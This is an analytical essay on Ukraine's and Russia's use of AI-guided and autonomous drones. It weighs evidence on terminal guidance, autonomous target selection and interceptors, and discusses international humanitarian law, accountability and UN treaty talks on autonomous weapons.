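Software can be useful under jamming without being necessary, and for most of 2024 and 2025 controlling drones through fibre-optic cables worked better. The Institute for the Study of War found that both armies had trouble with machine vision in that period and turned to mass-producing fibre-optic drones instead. Russia was ahead from mid-2024, with drones that were simple enough to mass-produce and could strike armoured vehicles precisely. According to Euromaidan Press, Russian forces eventually used them to retake most of the territory Ukraine had captured in the Kursk region.

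Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, said that fibre optics had proved "far more effective than AI-based targeting", which often failed in unusual situations.

But a cable-guided drone can fly only as far as its cable reaches, and it has to carry the spool. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs the Ukrainian organisation Dignitas, said in 2025 that AI targeting worked best between 40 and 120 kilometres, against fixed and valuable targets such as radars and jamming stations. Units generally avoided it near the front, where it might hit Ukrainian soldiers. If Axe is right about the convoys, the software has since become good enough to chase vehicles at those distances too. The case for terminal guidance is therefore strongest well behind the front, where a cable cannot reach and a radio link is hardest to keep, and weaker closer in, where cables already work.

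A trial in the first half of 2026 might have shown whether better radios could compete as well, but Ukraine's Ministry of Defence withheld the technical details for security reasons. According to the ministry's *Brave1 tests a new type of FPV drones in field trials*, eight manufacturers tested a new type of FPV drone that flew missions of up to 25 kilometres and hit targets under several kinds of electronic warfare. Some of the designs completed the full set of tests. The drones may have used stronger radio links, guidance software, cables or some combination. The trial is evidence against the need for autonomy at that range if they relied on radios, but evidence for it if they relied on software.

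### Drones that choose their own targets

There is much less evidence for full autonomy. In June 2026 the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar two years earlier. Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters towards the front to attack whatever they found, with no video or connection to an operator. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that piloted drones surveyed the area afterwards, and that the Ukrainians concluded from this survey that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

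Kokhanovskyy is the only named witness in that account and in Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which treats his statement as confirmation but adds the words "if true". He also has a stake in the matter, since he is building an autonomous interceptor system and wants Ukraine to relax its rules. Because the drones sent back no video, the deaths are inferred from what the survey flights found later.

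Even if the account of the test is accurate, it shows little about how well a drone can choose targets. Ten drones hit perhaps three targets. The other seven may have missed, found nothing or hit something another drone had already struck. Kokhanovskyy said the drones would kill everything they saw, so the test gives no evidence that they could tell a soldier from a civilian. The test was a one-off, and one academic who spoke to New Scientist concluded that it must have shown the military value of keeping a human in the loop.

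Fedorov said that a drone that chooses its own targets has struck in occupied Crimea. He was better placed to know, having only just left the Defence Ministry, but he may have had a business interest in the drone. Kramer's account of the interview doesn't give the number of strikes, the hit rate or a description of the targets. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, says there have been no reports of deaths from these attacks. It is not known whether the targets moved, so the drone may not have needed to choose them.

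There is more physical evidence about Russia's drones. On 6 July 2026, a Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. It was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Ukrainian investigators found cameras and Nvidia minicomputers in the wreckage of such drones, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was not encrypted, so they could also examine its stored terrain images and its code, which they said showed the kinds of target it had been trained to recognise.

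Almost all of this comes from the Ukrainian side, although New York Times reporters photographed the minicomputers in two other drones. The missing antennas are good evidence that no pilot was steering at the end. The claim that software chose the target depends more on the investigators' reading of the code.

The investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and that the drone then picked an object there, such as a propane tank. Jamming the control link could not have stopped the attack. Letting software choose the tank would have made the strike more destructive, but it was not needed to get past jamming, because a petrol station does not move and Russia could have struck it without software choosing anything.

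Other Russian drones may do more of the searching for targets themselves. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, a strike drone that identifies and selects its own targets, near Pokrovsk in October 2025. It also describes the Geran-4, new in 2026, as able to detect and strike targets by itself.

All such drones depend on recognition software, and claims conflict about whether decoys can fool it. CSIS says inflatable tanks and false artillery positions can confuse the software, but also that AI can identify decoys that fool the human eye. WhoWhatWhy reported in 2025 that The Fourth Law's system could tell a truck, a decoy and a tank apart. The Institute for the Study of War describes combat footage from January 2024 that shows how recognition can fail. A Russian Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle,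 then swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris.

Such errors matter more as drones take over target selection from pilots. With terminal guidance, a pilot marks the target, so a decoy has to fool the pilot first. When the drone searches alone, no pilot is there to catch a decoy or an error like the one Volkov described, mistaking a puddle for a truck.

### Interceptor drones

Interceptors avoid much of this difficulty because they don't have to tell soldiers from civilians. Their targets, Shahed-type drones, carry no people and look like little else in the sky. An interceptor could still chase a friendly aircraft or crash on a house.

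In the 95%-automated system that Fedorov announced in June 2026, an operator follows incoming drones in real time, selects one and gives the command to engage, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Next-generation interceptors*. The interceptor then flies to the drone, identifies it, tracks it and attacks. Because a person chooses the target, this is closer to terminal guidance over a long distance than to autonomous target selection.

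The ministry gives a faster response to mass attacks as its reason for automating the process and does not mention jamming. The number of pilots is also a constraint. Euromaidan Press reports that human pilots struggle to operate more than five drones at once, so 700 interceptors in the air together would need at least 140 pilots.

The developer went from prototype to combat in less than a year. The ministry does not give the number of launches or interceptions, or explain what the 95% figure measures. Results may worsen as Russia adapts, for instance by programming its drones to swerve when an interceptor approaches.

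People can still approve targets when the flight is automated. Kokhanovskyy's planned battery of 64 interceptors still needs a person at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal. If each approval took five seconds, one operator would need more than five minutes to approve 64 attacks, which could be too slow in a large raid. Four operators could do it in 80 seconds.

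## How campaigners, lawyers and analysts respond

Most objections to autonomous weapons start from the concern that even a drone that hits every time can hit the wrong person. Three organisations press for international rules on these weapons: Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups; Human Rights Watch, which investigates abuses; and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes international humanitarian law.

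Campaigners, lawyers and analysts mostly discuss autonomous weapons in general. In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots called for a treaty that would prohibit some of these weapons, regulate others and keep "meaningful human control over the use of force". In August 2026 the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, jointly called for binding rules. "We are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line," they warned, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

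Their remarks about Ukraine are milder. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that campaigners say militaries have already tested or used killer robots in Ukraine and Gaza. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists Ukraine among 15 states that abstained on a UN resolution. The organisation wrote that many of the states it listed were investing heavily in military AI, but did not specify which. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told UNITED24 Media for its August 2026 article on Ukraine's battlefield AI, "There's a need, clearly, for clarity." Ukraine could provide such clarity without giving up terminal guidance.

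### Recognising a civilian

International humanitarian law forbids attacks on civilians, on fighters incapacitated by wounds and on fighters who surrender. A soldier who raises his hands to surrender is protected at once, even though he is still wearing the same uniform and standing beside the same vehicle. Critics argue that software cannot judge who is protected, because it classifies what a camera shows, and a person's status can depend on what he is doing and why.

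AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War*, by a writer who spent time with drone units in Ukraine, reports that autonomous targeting systems struggle to tell combatants from noncombatants. It also describes troops who wear civilian clothes to avoid drones. Software that identifies soldiers by their uniforms would miss these troops, but training it to detect them would put civilians at risk.

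Fedorov, then defence minister, told Kramer in May 2026 that "the risks are not as high as you think". Kramer's profile includes no evidence from him for this claim. His aides gave a better answer, saying that for now the technology mostly identified military equipment, not soldiers. Civilians don't drive tanks, so software that recognises tanks can avoid most of the hard judgements about people. The answer is weaker for trucks and vans, which civilians also drive, and even a tank's crew may be trying to surrender.

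The aides were also describing the current situation. According to Kramer, the ministry's library of more than 5 million annotated battlefield videos includes footage of people running or hiding as drones close in. Developers could use it to train software to hunt people, or to recognise when someone has stopped fighting. Fedorov's own target for Russian casualties required hitting people, whether a person or software aimed the drones.

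Fedorov expects the problem to fade as robots take over the fighting and people leave the "kill zone", the miles-wide strip along the front that drones dominate. That may happen, but the case for drones that choose their own targets is strongest for moving targets far behind the front, where civilians still live and drive. In the occupied regions most of those civilians are Ukrainian, so Ukraine has its own reason for caution.

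Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026), a briefing for talks in Geneva that June, warns that armies are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it properly and that the battlefield has become a testing ground. The warning is about military AI in general, but Fedorov had used nearly the same words about Ukraine, promoting the war to foreign defence companies as a test bed.

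Ukraine can reply that combat provides data no proving ground could, and that the Defence Ministry tested guidance modules in September 2026 before recommending any. But that trial did not measure whether a drone would avoid attacking a civilian vehicle. This omission matters little while a pilot marks the target, but it becomes very important once a pilot no longer does.

### Who answers for a mistake

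Suppose a drone searching a road on its own kills a family in a van. The operator never saw the van, the commander approved only the area, and the developer's software had passed its tests. A war crime generally requires intent or knowledge, so possibly none of them committed one. The state is still responsible for what its armed forces do and may owe compensation, but that puts less pressure on the people making the decisions than the risk of prosecution would.

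Ukrainian officials say a person decides on each strike and can therefore answer for it. Andrew Hoskins, professor of AI, memory and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop was "a nonsensical argument", because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. He argued that everyone is happy when an operator agrees with the AI and it is right, but that it changes nothing if the operator disagrees and later turns out to have been right.

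His argument is strongest when software proposes a target and a person has only seconds to approve it. A pilot who finds and marks a truck himself has no software suggestion to defer to, but he does when software picks out vehicles before he notices them, as some Ukrainian soldiers say theirs does. Both campaigners and supporters of full autonomy could use the argument. If human approval is already a formality, supporters of full autonomy could say that little is lost by dropping it, while campaigners could demand that operators get more time and better pictures.

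One academic thinks more highly of human control than Hoskins does, and took the one-off test near Bakhmut as a sign that human operators are militarily valuable. That reading is plausible, but Ukraine could also have stopped because the software was immature or because of the ministry's rules.

### Survival, law and imitation

Hoskins also expects Ukraine to use "whatever means possible" because it faces "an existential threat", and he said international humanitarian law would always clash with that to some extent. He was describing how states behave, but Ukrainian officials go further and offer survival as a justification, as Tsvok did when he called military AI a matter of "our survival".

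Critics answer that the law exists for exactly such wars and binds a country defending itself as much as its attacker. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres said in November 2026 that even war has limits. The critics seem right about the law, but it leaves Ukraine more room than the appeal to survival implies, because it does not forbid a weapon merely for being autonomous.

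Using categories from British defence policy, Breeze (2023) argues in *AI in Weapons Systems Evidence* that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves, provided that states carry out legal reviews of new weapons, and that the difficulty lies in how armies operate them. Existing law is enough for weapons that a person operates or that assist an operator, and armies have used such weapons for decades, including the American Patriot air defence missile. This argument covers terminal guidance fairly well, but not drones that search for targets by themselves. Such a drone may fail to recognise an ambulance, and that risk remains even if Ukraine needs the drone to survive.

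The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine* defends Ukraine more broadly, arguing that it is matching its use of AI with new legal safeguards and human rights protections. This argument is weaker for drones, because the government's white paper on AI left out the military and the detailed guidelines for soldiers are only recommendations.

Another worry is that other countries and armed groups will copy Ukraine. A 2025 UN resolution, which Stop Killer Robots called "a modest approach", lists an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and proliferation to non-state groups among the dangers of autonomous weapons. Ukraine has opened one route for the technology to spread. In April 2026, the Defence Ministry let companies from allied countries train AI models on its battlefield data through a programme called Avenger Labs, on condition that Ukraine received the models. About 20 companies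 had expressed interest by May, according to Kramer, and Fedorov called the arrangement "a win-win approach". Limiting access to allies may not control who eventually buys weapons based on the models.

Ukraine's best reply is that the arms race would continue even if it held back. Russia already flies drones that appear to pick their own targets, and the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. If Ukraine alone showed restraint, it would be at a military disadvantage. This is a good argument against one-sided restraint but a poor one against a treaty that also bound Russia, since such a treaty could slow the arms race that Ukraine's own government has warned about.

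### Has a person decided?

Much of the dispute is about what counts as a human decision. In the earlier example of the Russian supply truck, a pilot marks the truck from 500 metres away, the link fails, and the drone, flying at 100 kilometres an hour, hits it 18 seconds later. The pilot chose that truck and saw what was around it.

A soldier who fires a Javelin anti-tank missile is in much the same position. He locks the missile on to a vehicle before launch, and then it steers itself and he cannot call it back. An artillery shell cannot be recalled either, and it can be in the air for longer than 18 seconds. If those count as human decisions, so does the use of these drones.

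Suppose the truck turns out to be an ambulance. It was already an ambulance when the pilot marked it, so the wrong decision was made by a person. The legal test is whether the pilot did everything feasible to check. With a working link, his view would have kept improving until impact, but with terminal guidance he may have to rely on what he could see when he marked the vehicle. Through the same camera without zoom, a vehicle 2,000 metres away covers about a sixteenth as many pixels as one at 500 metres. The longer lock-on ranges that manufacturers advertise therefore help against jamming but make a mistaken mark more likely, unless the camera improves as well.

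Suppose instead that the truck really is military, and its crew climbs out and surrenders after the pilot marks it. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Ukraine and Russia, requires an attacker to call off a strike if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, and forbids attacks on people who have clearly surrendered. But once the link has failed, the pilot can neither see the surrender nor stop the drone. His decision was sound when he made it, and he has probably broken no rule, but the crew may still die, as could also happen with the missile.

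Unlike a Javelin missile, a drone piloted by radio or fibre-optic cable gives the attacker a chance to call off a strike after launch. An army that used terminal guidance where a cable would reach would give up that chance to spare people for the sake of convenience or cost. It would give up much less where the target was beyond the reach of a cable, or where jamming would cut the radio link anyway.

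Flight time also matters, because the drone needs 72 seconds to cover 2,000 metres, long enough for a van driving at 50 kilometres an hour to travel a kilometre and pull up beside the truck. The pilot chose only the truck, so if the software loses it and locks on to the van, it hits a target that no person chose. A missile can also lose its target, so the comparison with missiles holds only if the drone's lock is about as dependable as a missile's, which the ministry could test.

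The case is different when an officer sends a drone to search a road for military trucks. The drone could strike an ambulance that nobody had looked at, let alone misjudged, and that might not have been on the road at launch. If a crew surrenders, nobody has seen them before or after. The Javelin is no longer a useful comparison, because its gunner has seen the target. A missile that homes in on any transmitting radar is a closer one, but it follows a signal that few civilian objects give off, and trucks have no such signal.

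A defender could reply that the officer still makes a real decision if he knows that almost everything on the road is military. This can be put in numbers. Let *p* be the share of vehicles on the road that are military, and suppose the software classifies 95 percent of military vehicles and 95 percent of civilian ones correctly. If the drone attacks whatever the software labels military, the share of its targets that really are military is

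0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)).

On a road where 95 percent of the traffic is military, 99.7 percent of the targets are military too, but half the targets are civilian on a road where only 5 percent of the traffic is military. The software is equally good in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from which road the officer chooses.

A launch order can involve serious human judgement, at least when the drone operates for a short time in a place that civilians have left. That judgement is about probabilities, however, and the person in the van becomes a victim without anyone having considered him. Fedorov's call for cheap drones that search for targets and destroy them implies accepting this, which campaigners who want human control over the use of force reject. They have less to object to in terminal guidance. A treaty of the kind Stop Killer Robots wants could allow it and regulate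 how far away, or how long before impact, a pilot may mark a target.

### Ukraine's votes and the Geneva conference

Ukraine has voted cautiously at the UN. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. Ukraine was one of 15 countries that abstained, according to the roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania also abstained, which suggests that fear of Russia played a part, although China, India and Iran abstained too.

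A year later the vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the states that opposed the resolution or abstained, and Ukraine is not among them. Ukraine either voted in favour or was one of the 16 members that did not vote. Even a vote in favour would have committed it to little, because the resolution only called on states to finish drafting the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

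That drafting took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty through which 128 countries discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. In early September 2026 they agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) presented the text as a first step towards treaty talks. Løvold (2026) called it heavily watered down in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

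Russia objected to the agenda when the treaty's review conference opened on 16 November. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued informal talks to get around its veto. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued two days after the opening, urged states to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control. By midweek, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

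In the CCW, however, one objection is enough to block a decision. Løvold describes how the majority's proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 was weakened overnight between Friday and Saturday. At about 2:00 the draft still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 both phrases were gone, and states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Government experts are to report back in 2028, and the decision does not settle whether the instrument will be binding.

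Like Russia, the United States resisted binding rules, proposing five more years of talks on optional guidelines, Stanciuc reported. Stanciuc also cited two EU diplomats who said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules. The ICRC regretted the outcome. Nicole van Rooijen, who runs Stop Killer Robots, said that delay put civilians at risk while armies were already using the technology.

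Ukraine's aims at the conference are hard to establish. Løvold reports no Ukrainian position, and the diplomats did not name Ukraine among the states that resisted. The result still suits Ukraine's drone programme, since no new rule will bind it before 2028 and Russia took most of the blame.

Løvold expects states that are serious about rules to pursue them outside the CCW. Russia could not veto a treaty there, but it could refuse to join, and Ukraine would then have to choose whether to accept limits that its enemy rejects. Ukraine has already faced that choice with the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which it joined and Russia never did. In 2025 Ukraine moved to leave that treaty.
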